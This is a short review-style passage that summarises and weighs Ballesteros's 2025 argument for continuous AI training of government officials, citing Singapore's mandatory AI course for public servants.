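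In *Learning as infrastructure*, Ballesteros (2025) argues that delay now harms governments more than careful early experiments do. She wants continuous training for officials and cites Singapore, which requires all public servants to take a course on AI. She does not measure the harm from delay, and a compulsory course can become a formality. But training is easier to revise than a law, and officials who understand AI are more likely to notice when a rule is based on a forecast that has proved wrong.
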